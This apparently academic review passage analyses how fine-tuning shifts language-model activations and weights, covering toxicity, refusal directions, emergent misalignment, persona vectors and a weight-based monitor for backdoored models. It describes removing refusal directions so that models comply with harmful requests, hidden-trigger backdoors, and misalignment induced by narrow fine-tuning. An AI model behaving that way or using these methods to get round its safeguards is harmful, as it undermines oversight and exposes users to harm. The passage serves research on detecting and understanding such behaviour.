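$$t^l = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{true}}} h^l(s) - \frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{false}}} h^l(s),$$

where hˡ(s) is the residual stream at the last token of statement s. With harmful and harmless requests in place of true and false statements, the same formula gives a refusal direction.

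The alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the activations. For toxicity, the probe estimates the probability that a text is toxic as σ(wᵀx̄ + b), where x̄ is the final-layer residual stream averaged over the text's tokens and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The learned vector w is used as the toxicity direction.

These methods can give quite different directions for the same data. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and toxic texts average 1 higher than other texts on both. The difference of means is (1, 1). If the first coordinate has a variance of 100 within each group and the second a variance of 1, the first is a poor guide to whether a text is toxic. For normally distributed, uncorrelated coordinates, the best probe divides each difference by its variance, giving (0.01, 1). The two directions are 44 degrees apart,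 so an update could align well with one and much less with the other.

Given a unit vector v, we can measure how much of a write matrix's update lies along v, or we can run the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and project the average change in activations onto v. The change in activations includes the effects of updates in all earlier layers, so the two measurements can differ greatly. They had opposite signs in the earliest detailed study of this kind.

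### DPO and toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT2-medium, a small language model from OpenAI, less toxic. They treat the output of each MLP as a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i^\top x),$$

where σ is now the MLP's activation function. The value vector vᵢ is a column of the down projection, and the key vector kᵢ, a row of the input matrix, determines which inputs activate the neuron.

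A toxicity probe trained on 561,808 labelled online comments classified 94 percent of held-out comments correctly. Many of the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe promoted insults or swear words when multiplied by the unembedding. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final residual stream during generation lowered the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe direction instead lowered it to 0.245, and DPO lowered it to 0.208.

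DPO reduced toxicity while barely changing the weights. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. After training, earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' key vectors, so those neurons were less active and wrote less toxic content into the stream.

Lee and colleagues expected the value vectors in those earlier layers to have moved in the same direction as the stream, but most had moved in the opposite direction. This is because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training changes its value vector by −0.02 along some direction, the neuron's output changes by (−0.1)(−0.02), or +0.002, along that direction. GPT-2 has 4,096 neurons in each layer and most are inactive at any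 moment, so these small changes add up. A negative cosine between a weight update and a behaviour direction therefore doesn't show that the update reduces the behaviour, because the effect also depends on the sign of the activations.

To confirm that the toxic vectors still worked after DPO, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, about the same as before DPO, and perplexity hardly changed. Ignoring bias terms, this scaling doesn't change which inputs have a positive dot product with a key vector, although Lee and colleagues describe it as enlarging the regions of activation space that trigger the toxic vectors. It only makes each neuron respond at least ten times as strongly to inputs that already activated it. So DPO can't have moved the residual stream completely out of these regions. The experiment also doesn't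 show that DPO worked mainly by reducing these neurons' activations, since amplifying them this much could restore toxicity however DPO had reduced it.

The training data is another reason for caution, because it makes some agreement between the probe and the effects of DPO likely. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic text in each DPO pair by using the probe to push GPT-2's activations towards toxicity, and DPO then trained the model to avoid that text.

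### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the role of the toxic neurons directly in GPT2-medium and three larger models. In each base model, they selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors aligned best with a toxicity probe. They then used activation patching, setting these neurons' activations to their post-DPO averages and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives the toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

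| | GPT2-medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| All neurons that reduce toxicity patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

Patching the toxic neurons produced 24 percent of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT2-medium, 17 percent in Mistral and about 3 percent in Llama and Gemma. A few toxic neurons therefore explain only part of DPO's effect even in GPT2-medium, the model in which Lee and colleagues developed this explanation, and almost none of it in Llama or Gemma.

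Most of the reduction came from small changes across the whole network. After DPO, 52 to 58 percent of MLP neurons contributed less to the toxicity direction, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues divide the neurons that contributed less into four groups, based on whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its average activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT2-medium and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma.

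The four groups are less informative about DPO than they may seem. Together they include every neuron whose contribution fell, so patching them keeps only the changes that help. Even random changes would lower the contribution of about half the neurons. In the three larger models, each group holds between 20 and 30 percent of the selected neurons, close to the 25 percent that random signs would produce. The patching result is more informative because it shows that many small changes along one direction can account for most of what DPO does.

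Yang and colleagues then reproduced the effect without using anything from the DPO model. They selected the 55 percent of neurons best aligned with the probe and raised or lowered each activation by 1 percent, whichever reduced toxicity. This lowered Llama's toxicity score to 0.241, the same as DPO, and lowered the other models' scores further than DPO did. The text was somewhat worse by one measure, word overlap with real Wikipedia passages, which was 0.196 in Llama compared with 0.221 after DPO. A direction computed from the embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words also worked, though less well in most models.

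One direction doesn't capture all of toxicity. Subtracting the probe direction achieved between 50 and 94 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity, with slightly higher perplexity. When Yang and colleagues replaced the probe in GPT2-medium with several toxicity directions, many value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. An update could therefore reduce insults and increase sexual content while its projection onto a single probe stayed the same.

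### Truthfulness and refusal after post-training

In toxicity studies, researchers examine how fine-tuning moves a model along a fixed direction. Du and colleagues tested whether the direction itself stays the same, so that a direction computed in the base model still works after post-training. They compared the base Llama-3.1-8B with an SFT version and the fully post-trained Instruct version, and ran many of the same tests on Mistral-7B.

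The truthfulness direction changed little in post-training, and the directions from the three Llama models had high cosine similarity. A probe computed on the base model classified statements in the Instruct model about as accurately as the Instruct model's own probe, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points on six sets of statements. Adding or subtracting the base direction also switched the post-trained models' answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as using their own directions. The effects differed by no more than 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. But the statements were short and simple, such as which country a city is in. The result shows that a model's judgement of such statements survives post-training, not that the model is honest in conversation.

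Refusal carries over much less well. Du and colleagues computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They removed each direction from the residual stream to see whether a model would stop refusing harmful requests, and added it to see whether the model would start refusing harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of Llama's responses that began with a refusal.

| Model | Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
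|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 21 | 1 |
| Base | Base | 17 | 59 |
| SFT | No intervention | 99 | 1 |
| SFT | SFT | 79 | 100 |
| SFT | Base | 99 | 85 |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1 | 100 |
| Instruct | SFT | 36 | 98 |
| Instruct | Base | 95 | 8 |

The Instruct model's refusals depend almost entirely on its own direction rather than the base model's. The same is true of Gemma-2-9B, where removing the base direction lowers refusals of harmful requests only from 98 to 87 percent, while removing the model's own direction eliminates them. Du and colleagues also count Qwen-1.5-0.5B as a failure of transfer, but removing the base direction there lowers refusals from 85 to 13 percent, close to the 4 percent reached by removing the model's own direction. Transfer therefore doesn't fail in every model.

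The refusal experiment was also less well matched than the one on truthfulness. Du and colleagues used the same layer and token position in all three Llama models for truthfulness, but for refusal they used the position that worked best in each model, which was the fourth token from the end of the prompt in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model, and the last in the Instruct model. The base model also had a different prompt format. These differences alone could make the directions less similar. And since the base model refused only a fifth of the harmful requests, its direction may mainly distinguish harmful topics from harmless ones and have little to do with refusing.

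Transfer from an Instruct model to its base model works better. Du and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that the Instruct model's refusal direction also works in the base model. This suggests that the base model's later layers can already turn that direction into a refusal, and that post-training mainly taught the model to activate it when a request is harmful. If so, much of the relevant weight change should be in the matrices that detect harmful requests, and looking only for updates that write along the refusal direction could miss it.

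### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, an unintended effect in which training on bad examples from one narrow area makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Betley came across the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning a model on insecure code for another experiment and then asking it about its own alignment. The effect is a useful test case because behaviour that spreads well beyond the training data may depend on something the model already had before fine-tuning.

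Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with LoRA, down to updates of rank one. A rank-one update has the form baᵀ, with input direction a and output direction b, as in the earlier worked example. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises the main finding from this line of work, that models trained on different narrow datasets ended up with nearly the same direction for misalignment in the residual stream. It adds that all these models were low-rank fine-tunes of a single released model. The finding therefore can't show whether other base models have an equivalent direction.

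The direction the update writes, b, is nearly orthogonal to the misalignment direction, with a cosine of 0.04 between b and the difference in mean activations. In a stream of 5,120 dimensions, a typical random cosine is about 0.014, so 0.04 is 2.9 standard deviations above zero and probably not a coincidence. But the misalignment direction accounts for only 0.16 percent of the energy that the update writes. The original study nevertheless concluded that the update needs the misalignment direction to cause misalignment, so later layers must convert what the update writes into movement along that direction. Anyone who had compared only the weights with the direction would have found a slight agreement and might well have dismissed it.

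This result also limits an argument in *Where is the Mind?* that fine-tuning is the same as steering if it adds a constant vector b to the residual stream and b lies along an existing persona direction. The argument is valid, but a rank-one update adds b(aᵀx), which is constant only if aᵀx is about the same for every token. Nor does b lie along the misalignment direction, since the cosine between them is 0.04. Fine-tuning might still produce something close to steering in later layers, after the network has processed the update's output.

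*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives some support to this weaker claim. It compares the activation shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes on the training prompts with those it causes on unrelated evaluation prompts, and finds moderate to high overlap. A similar shift on both would explain why the behaviour spreads. However, some overlap is unavoidable with low-rank updates, because a rank-one update writes along the same b for every prompt. A better test would compare this overlap with that of a harmless fine-tune of the same rank. The paper also finds that activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning could predict which evaluation questions would later get misaligned answers, so the outcome depends partly on the original model.

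Two models can share a direction without producing it in the same way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for attention heads that matter in several independently fine-tuned models and identifies three shared locations. In tests using fixed responses, activations at these locations in one model could partly replace those in another. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than high cosine similarity between directions, but the models may still differ because the replacement was only partial.

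Researchers also disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the effect but finds it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Response length largely explained why a handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. With the lengths evened out and the content kept the same, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The study found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment.

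A misalignment direction computed as a difference of means could reflect response length, just as it can reflect topic or tone. If the misaligned responses are shorter than the aligned ones, a fine-tune that only shortens the model's answers will appear to move towards misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) isolate a representation of general misalignment and propose using it for monitoring. Any such monitor should be tested on harmless fine-tunes whose responses match those of the misaligned ones in length, format and topic.

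### Persona vectors

The misalignment direction comes from models that are already misaligned, so it can't show what the original model contained. Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem with persona vectors. They prompted a model to show a trait, prompted it again to suppress the trait, and took the difference between its average activations. No fine-tuning is involved, so the vector is available before any training begins. For a persona vector v̂ of length one, the shift caused by fine-tuning is

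$$\hat v^\top(\bar x_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar x_{\text{original}}),$$

where each x̄ is an average over the same prompts. *Where is the Mind?* reports that these vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced, and that intervening on them could control the changes.

When the shift along the vector correlates with the trait, models that move further along it tend to show more of the trait, but the correlation doesn't measure how much of the total movement the vector accounts for. If every fine-tune moves the activations by 10 units in other directions and between 0 and 1 unit along v̂, the correlation could be perfect even though v̂ never accounts for more than about 1 percent of the squared movement. That would be enough for a warning system, but it would be little help in identifying what else the fine-tuning had changed. Intervening on the vectors also changes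 the trait, which is better evidence that they are involved in causing it.

*Personality Vector* (2025) reports an apparently much closer match. It compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompted to adopt a personality with a version fine-tuned to have that personality, and finds cosines above 0.90 in every layer. The paper presents this as evidence that fine-tuning brings out traits already latent in the model. However, the cosines seem to compare whole activations instead of changes from the original model, and activations on the same questions are similar anyway. For example, if the two activations share a component of length 10, and prompting and fine-tuning each add a change of length 3, with all three at right angles to one another, the activations have a cosine of 100/109, or 0.92, even though the changes have a cosine of 0. Subtracting the original model's activations before computing the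 cosines would remove this problem.

Persona vectors seem to form well before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts them from successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and adds them to the finished Instruct model. Vectors from early checkpoints still changed how strongly the Instruct model expressed each of four traits. The study concludes that post-training mostly adjusts how strongly a persona shows, and that most of the suppression happens during DPO. These results are closer to what Du and colleagues found for truthfulness than for refusal. However, steering is a weak test of whether a direction has stayed the same, because a vector at 60 degrees to the current persona vector still has half its length along it, and adding a large enough multiple of it could have a clear effect.

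### Directions in weight space

All these directions lie in the residual stream, so comparing them with a weight update requires choosing a layer, a token position and a set of prompts. Representing the behaviour as a change in the weights avoids these choices. *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced the task vector, which combines the weight updates of all the model's matrices. Adding a task vector to a model improves its performance on the task, and subtracting it is meant to reduce that performance.

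A task vector mixes the behaviour of interest with everything else the model learned from the same data. Fierro and Roger deal with this in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026) by fine-tuning the same model twice, once on examples of a behaviour and once on examples of its opposite. They generated the examples by instructing a model to show the trait or its opposite, and left the instruction out of the training data. If τ₊ and τ₋ are the two updates, the direction for the behaviour is

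$$w = \tau_+ - \tau_- = \theta_+ - \theta_-,$$

where θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two fine-tuned models. Whatever both models learned equally, such as the format and the typical length of an answer, cancels out.

An example with two weights shows why the contrastive direction helps. Suppose the update for bad behaviour is (5, 1) and the update for good behaviour is (5, −1), where the 5 comes from learning the format. A harmless fine-tune in the same format has the update (5, 0). Its cosine with the bad update is 0.98, which would look like strong evidence of misalignment. Subtracting the good update from the bad one gives the contrastive direction (0, 2), whose cosine with the harmless update is 0. Its cosine with the bad update is only 0.20, so even a successful detector may give small values.

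To detect emergent misalignment, Fierro and Roger computed the cosine between an "evil" weight direction and the updates from new fine-tunes. They built some versions of the direction from datasets that cause emergent misalignment and others from questions about personality. Updates from misaligned fine-tunes generally had higher cosines than updates from control fine-tunes. The controls are essential because almost any two updates that share a starting model and a data format will have a cosine far above that of two random directions. In a space of ten million weights, a typical random cosine is about 0.0003.

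The method needs no prompt that makes the model misbehave, which activation-based methods often do. This could be valuable if a model behaves badly only in rare situations. But the separation had several exceptions, and Fierro and Roger call the evidence preliminary. The method reduces an entire update to one number, which gives a developer little to act on. The direction also comes from examples of misbehaviour that people can recognise, so it may miss subtler kinds. Nor would it be likely to detect a model that reasons its way into harmful actions without training having strengthened any harmful disposition. (Decomposing an update without choosing a behaviour in advance avoids the need for examples, but someone then has to work out what each component does.)

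Fierro and Roger also showed that adding or subtracting the weight direction could reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, or induce misalignment. This often worked on prompts further from the training examples than activation steering could handle without harming the model's general abilities. When fine-tuning for a task had made a model more sycophantic or less willing to refuse, the method partly reversed the change and kept the gains on the task.

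This confirms that w is more than a fingerprint of the training data. It doesn't yet confirm that a new model is misaligned because its update has a component along w. To test that, one could remove the component,

$$\tau' = \tau - \frac{\tau^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

and see whether the misalignment disappears. At a cosine of 0.1 this would remove only 1 percent of the update's energy, so a large drop in misalignment would be strong evidence, particularly if removing an equally large component along some other direction had no effect.

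### Whether the base model used the direction

An alignment between fine-tuning and a behaviour direction does not by itself show that the base model already had the behaviour and that training only switched it on or off. The base model may use the direction for something related, such as recognising that a request is about weapons, and fine-tuning may have given it a new effect. A direction found in the base model may also separate two kinds of text without any later layer using it.

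Interventions come closer to answering the question, but adding a direction and removing it test different things. In Du and colleagues' experiments on the base version of Llama, adding the base model's own refusal direction raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 59 percent, so the direction is enough to cause refusals. Removing the direction lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21 to 17 percent, a drop well within the noise for 100 prompts. There is therefore little sign that the base model relies on this direction when it refuses without intervention.

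Removing the Instruct model's own direction lowered its refusals from 98 to 1 percent, which is strong evidence that the post-trained model relies on that direction. The base model may not have relied on it, because post-training could have created the reliance. To test this, one would remove the same direction from the base model on prompts that the base model already refuses fairly often. Removing random directions as well would show whether removing any direction disrupts refusal.

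The argument that emergent misalignment comes from a pre-existing persona has a similar gap. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* relies partly on earlier work about a persona axis, which in base models promotes human helper roles rather than an artificial identity. That earlier work did not evaluate any fine-tuned models, so the paper describes applying the axis to misalignment as an extrapolation. The axis could support a helpful human character in the base model and an AI assistant's identity after post-training, so a shift along it could mean something different in each model.

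## Identifying what a model learned from the strongest directions of its update

A supervised behaviour direction can reveal only a behaviour that someone thought to look for. People who download a fine-tuned model often know little about its training data, so they may not know which behaviours to look for. If the base model is also public, they can compute the update, take its strongest directions and try to work out what each one does.

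Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turned this idea into a method for monitoring a model while it runs. They argue that methods based on activations need examples of the unknown behaviour. In one of their tests, principal component analysis separated prompts with a hidden trigger from other prompts when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained 10. The weights reflect the training data even when nobody outside the developer has seen it.

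### How the monitoring works

The output-side singular vectors uᵢ of the updates to each layer's two write matrices are directions in the residual stream. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest from each matrix, or 40 per layer. They then run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and, at every token, compute the cosine between each uᵢ and the residual stream after its layer. For each direction, they record the lowest and highest cosines, separately for the user's tokens and the model's. Their monitor flags a new input if any direction's cosine at any token falls outside its recorded range by more than 0.01.

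False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen. If n − 1 ordinary inputs have set a range, a new ordinary input is equally likely to take any place in the ordering of all n, so it falls outside the range with probability 2/n. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 2,320 ranges, because the method leaves out the last three layers and keeps two ranges per direction. After 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 10 percent. The measured rates are mostly below 1 percent, probably because an unusual input tends to be extreme along many directions at once. The bound would also hold for random directions, so a low rate of false alarms doesn't show that the chosen directions mean anything.

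The cosine also depends on what the stream already contains, not just on what the update adds. For an input x to the matrix, the update adds σᵢ(vᵢᵀx) along uᵢ, but the stream may already have a component along uᵢ from the base weights or earlier layers. Suppose this component is 4 for one input and 0 for another, and the update adds 1 to both. If the two streams are otherwise similar, the first input will have a much higher cosine. An extreme cosine therefore identifies an input that is unusual along a direction that training changed, but the new behaviour may not appear on that input.

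### Hidden triggers and unlearned topics

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama-2-7B with hidden triggers, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They also tested it on three models that had undergone "unlearning", which is fine-tuning meant to suppress a subject, and there the monitor should flag questions about that subject. The table gives the percentage of inputs with triggers or about suppressed subjects that the monitor flagged by the end of the response, and the percentage of ordinary conversations it flagged by mistake.

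| Model | Flagged correctly (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger, LoRA (four of five models) | 100 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Hidden trigger, LoRA (remaining model) | 66.7 | 0.2 |
| Hidden trigger, full fine-tuning (three trigger designs) | 93.3 to 100 | 0.6 |
| Hidden trigger, reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.8 | 0.7 |
| Unlearned: Harry Potter | 91.0 | 1.8 |
| Unlearned: hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2 | 0.7 |
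| Unlearned: harmful content in general | 95.4 | 0.9 |

The paper's summary reports detection rates of 93 to 100 percent for hidden triggers, a range that excludes the LoRA model's 66.7 percent. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to trigger words that are common in ordinary conversations. But when they retrained that model with different trigger words, the rate rose only to 69.7 percent. The quality of the training data may also matter. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, which produced incoherent text, had average detection rates of 99, 56 and 73 percent for the three trigger designs.

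In the fully fine-tuned models, the triggers began to work after about 250 training steps, but in six of the nine models the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. The update may have begun to respond to the trigger by then, or the monitor may have flagged these prompts because a rare string is unusual along many directions, including ones unrelated to the update. Running the same monitor with random directions would distinguish between these explanations.

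One partial check is to decompose the fine-tuned matrices without first subtracting the base weights. On the five models trained with reinforcement learning, the resulting directions detected every trigger in two but only 7 to 45 percent in the other three, even with thresholds loose enough to flag 10 percent of ordinary conversations. Subtracting the base weights therefore clearly helps in those three. In the other two, we can't tell whether the update's directions were needed, because the fine-tuned matrix contains the update and may share some of its strongest directions.

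The size of the activation change was a much less reliable signal of a hidden trigger than its direction. Zhong and Raghunathan flagged prompts on which the fine-tuned model's activations differed most from the base model's. With a false alarm rate of 2 percent on ordinary conversations, this caught 12 to 97 percent of triggered prompts, depending on the model. It also flagged 39 to 85 percent of harmful prompts with no trigger. Safety training and the hidden trigger both change the activations, so the two can't be distinguished by the size of the change alone.

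To test whether the flagged directions affect behaviour, Zhong and Raghunathan removed them from the residual stream. Unlearning had lowered the second unlearned model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent. Removing the flagged directions raised it to 39.7 percent, or to 56.2 percent with thresholds that also flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary conversations. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. In the model trained against harmful content, removing the flagged directions made an attack that had failed before work on 82 percent of harmful requests. This is good evidence that those updates depend on the flagged directions.

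In the Harry Potter model, by contrast, removing the directions brought back some references to the books, but the model still gave the wrong author and invented plot details. The monitor still caught 91 percent of questions about the books, so a direction can be a good indicator of what training changed even if removing it doesn't undo the change.

### Labelling the directions of released models

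Nobody planted a known behaviour in most released models, so someone has to work out what their directions respond to. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each direction, they took 10 conversations from those with the highest cosines and 10 from those with the lowest. A language model then summarised each group in at most ten words. The table shows how often some words appeared in these labels. (Goel and colleagues, in work from 2025, instead train models to describe weight differences in words.)

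| Word in label | OLMo (%) | Qwen (%) | Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 49.8 | 66.5 | 47.1 |
| Translation | 3.6 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Refusal | 1.6 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Mathematics or formula | 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Emoji | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Some predictions based on the labels were correct. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. Qwen's high rate fits its many emoji labels. But OLMo had slightly fewer emoji labels than Llama and used emoji far more often, so the number of labels is at best a rough guide to how often a model does something.

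OLMo's training data is public, which allows a more direct check. Zhong and Raghunathan sampled 3,000 examples each from its SFT and DPO data. About 0.1 percent concerned Midjourney, and three labels mentioned it. Politics made up 3.7 percent of the SFT sample and 1.7 percent of the DPO sample but appeared in no label. Marketing made up 5.8 and 3.7 percent and appeared in two labels. Their explanation is that material in the training data needn't change how the model behaves, and the base model may well have handled politics and marketing already. This is reasonable, but it means the labels can't be used to list what the training data contained.

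The labels may partly reflect the million conversations rather than the update. All three models had directions labelled with Midjourney, and the conversations include many Midjourney prompts in a distinctive, repetitive format. That format could produce extreme cosines along many directions, regardless of what the model had learned. Midjourney prompts came up much less often for the three unlearned models, which counts against this explanation, although those models processed fewer conversations. Labelling random directions in the same way would give a proper baseline.

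A label can also hide what a direction does. Of the ten most extreme conversations for one direction in Llama, the first and fourth were about Chinese politics, and the others ranged from programming to a Japanese menu. The top conversation alone would have suggested a political direction, but the ten-word label had to fit all ten conversations and mentioned only words cut off mid-sentence.

### Tuning vectors in specialised models

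Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, studied models specialised for medicine. They call the weight update a "tuning vector" because fine-tuning for a domain changes several abilities at once, including medical knowledge, writing quality and the ability to follow instructions.

One test of the tuning vector's importance was to subtract it from the fine-tuned model, which by definition should give back the base model. The table shows average accuracy on ten medical tests.

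| Medical model | Fine-tuned (%) | Tuning vector removed (%) | Starting model, tested directly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | 80.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| MediPhi | 79.3 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| Llama3-Aloe-8B-Alpha | 72.4 | 25.3 | 69.5 |

The first two rows are as expected. In the third, removing the vector should have lowered the score by about 3 points but lowered it by 47. Something other than the loss of medical training must have caused the extra drop, such as an error in the subtraction or a difference in the test set-up. The 65 percent relative drop that Tanwar and colleagues report for this model is therefore not evidence of how much the tuning vector contributes.

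To see which directions the update writes, Tanwar and colleagues also measured how much of it lies in the subspace spanned by the base matrix's left singular vectors, keeping enough of them to capture at least 99.75 percent of the matrix's energy. The paper's formula is a ratio of norms, but the reported scores match shares of energy. In the medical version of Llama, the scores were 0.98 for the MLP down projection and between 0.75 and 0.97 for the attention matrices, but only 0.28 for the MLP's gate and up projections. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly amplifies existing directions in attention and writes new ones into the MLP.

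The shapes of the matrices explain most of this. In Llama-3-8B, the gate and up projections map 4,096 dimensions to 14,336. Each base matrix's outputs span at most 4,096 dimensions, or 28.6 percent of the output space, so a random update would also score about 0.28. Qwen's projections map 3,584 dimensions to 18,944, so a random update would score about 0.19, and the medical update scores 0.20 and 0.21. The down projection has fewer outputs than inputs, so its retained singular vectors probably span nearly the whole output space, and almost any update would score close to 1.

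Correcting for chance reverses the conclusion for two other Qwen models. The gate and up updates score 0.46 and 0.44 in the coding model, and 0.35 and 0.33 in the mathematics model. All four scores are about twice the chance level, so the updates are biased towards directions the base matrix already writes. The scores don't measure directions in the residual stream, because the gate and up projections output to the MLP's hidden layer.

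Updates at nearly right angles can still interfere with each other. The medical update to Qwen was nearly at right angles to the mathematics and coding updates, while those two overlapped somewhat. Adding the medical and mathematics updates to the base model produced a model that was much better at medicine than the mathematics model, but it beat the medical model on only three of nine mathematics tests.

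### Reading the shift in activations

Another way to find out what fine-tuning changed is to start from the shift in activations instead of the weights. For a shift dₜ at token t with average d̄, the mean squared size of the shift splits into two parts:

$$\overline{\|d_t\|^2} = \|\bar d\|^2 + \overline{\|d_t - \bar d\|^2}.$$

The shift at each token is the sum of an average, which is constant across tokens, and a variation around that average. If the shift is (5, 1) at one token and (5, −1) at another, the average is (5, 0) and the variations are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Two recent methods use different parts of this sum, so they can produce quite different descriptions of the same fine-tune.

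In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the base and fine-tuned models. They average the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations, separately for each of the first five tokens. To turn an average difference into words, they insert a scaled copy of it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and record which tokens the model predicts. They also add the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

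Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average difference often revealed the fine-tuning topic. Depending on the type of model, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to that topic. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these tokens included "stocks" and words related to "invest". Adding the difference to that model's activations made it promote risky investments when asked for a joke. The 33 fine-tuned models ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had been trained to state false facts, give bad advice, keep a word hidden in a guessing game or express a preference for cats.

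Minder and colleagues then gave these results to a language model acting as an investigator, which could also send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It identified at least the broad purpose of the training for 91 percent of the models. An investigator without the activation differences did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. Identifying precise details was harder. The investigator with the activation differences scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30 percent of the models, while the other did so on 1 percent.

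In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) studies the varying part of the shift. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusal of harmful requests and tool use, and measured the shift on held-out examples of each task. He then subtracted the average, extracted the principal components of the remainder, and compared them with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can describe many of these directions in words.

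To connect a component with features, Chopra measured the cosine between the component and each feature's direction. Chopra also moved the base model's activations along the component by one standard deviation and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model then sorted the features into seven groups, such as code, reasoning and safety. Because the dictionary comes from the base model, it can represent a new direction only as a combination of old features.

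Each component accounts for a measurable share of the variation in the shift. In layer 7, the strongest component's share was 68 to 89 percent, depending on the task. In layer 22, it was only 17 to 33 percent, so labelling that component alone would miss at least two-thirds of the variation.

### Whether readable traces come from overfitting

The main objection to reading training topics in this way is that the traces may come from overfitting to narrow data. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake on every input. This constant shift towards the topic would be easy to read, but we would learn little from it about fine-tuning on varied data.

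The gradient of a weight matrix shows how this could happen. Suppose that, at each token, the upstream gradient is a shared part s plus unrelated variation, and the activation is a shared part m plus unrelated variation. Over N tokens, the gradient contains

$$N\,s\,m^\top,$$

while the unrelated terms typically grow only as √N. With 10,000 tokens, the shared term is 10,000 times its size for one token and the others only about 100 times theirs. Narrow data can therefore produce one dominant direction. On ordinary text, a constant shift towards cake would raise the loss, so including such text in training should push against it.

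Minder and colleagues tested the overfitting explanation in three models trained on false facts. With P as the projection onto the average difference, they replaced the fine-tuned activations by

$$P h_{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{fine-tuned}},$$

which puts back the original model's component along that one direction. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, so the shift helped with that data. The loss on ordinary text fell in Qwen and Llama, as overfitting predicts. In Gemma it rose slightly, but so did the loss after similar replacements along other directions, which makes the result hard to interpret.

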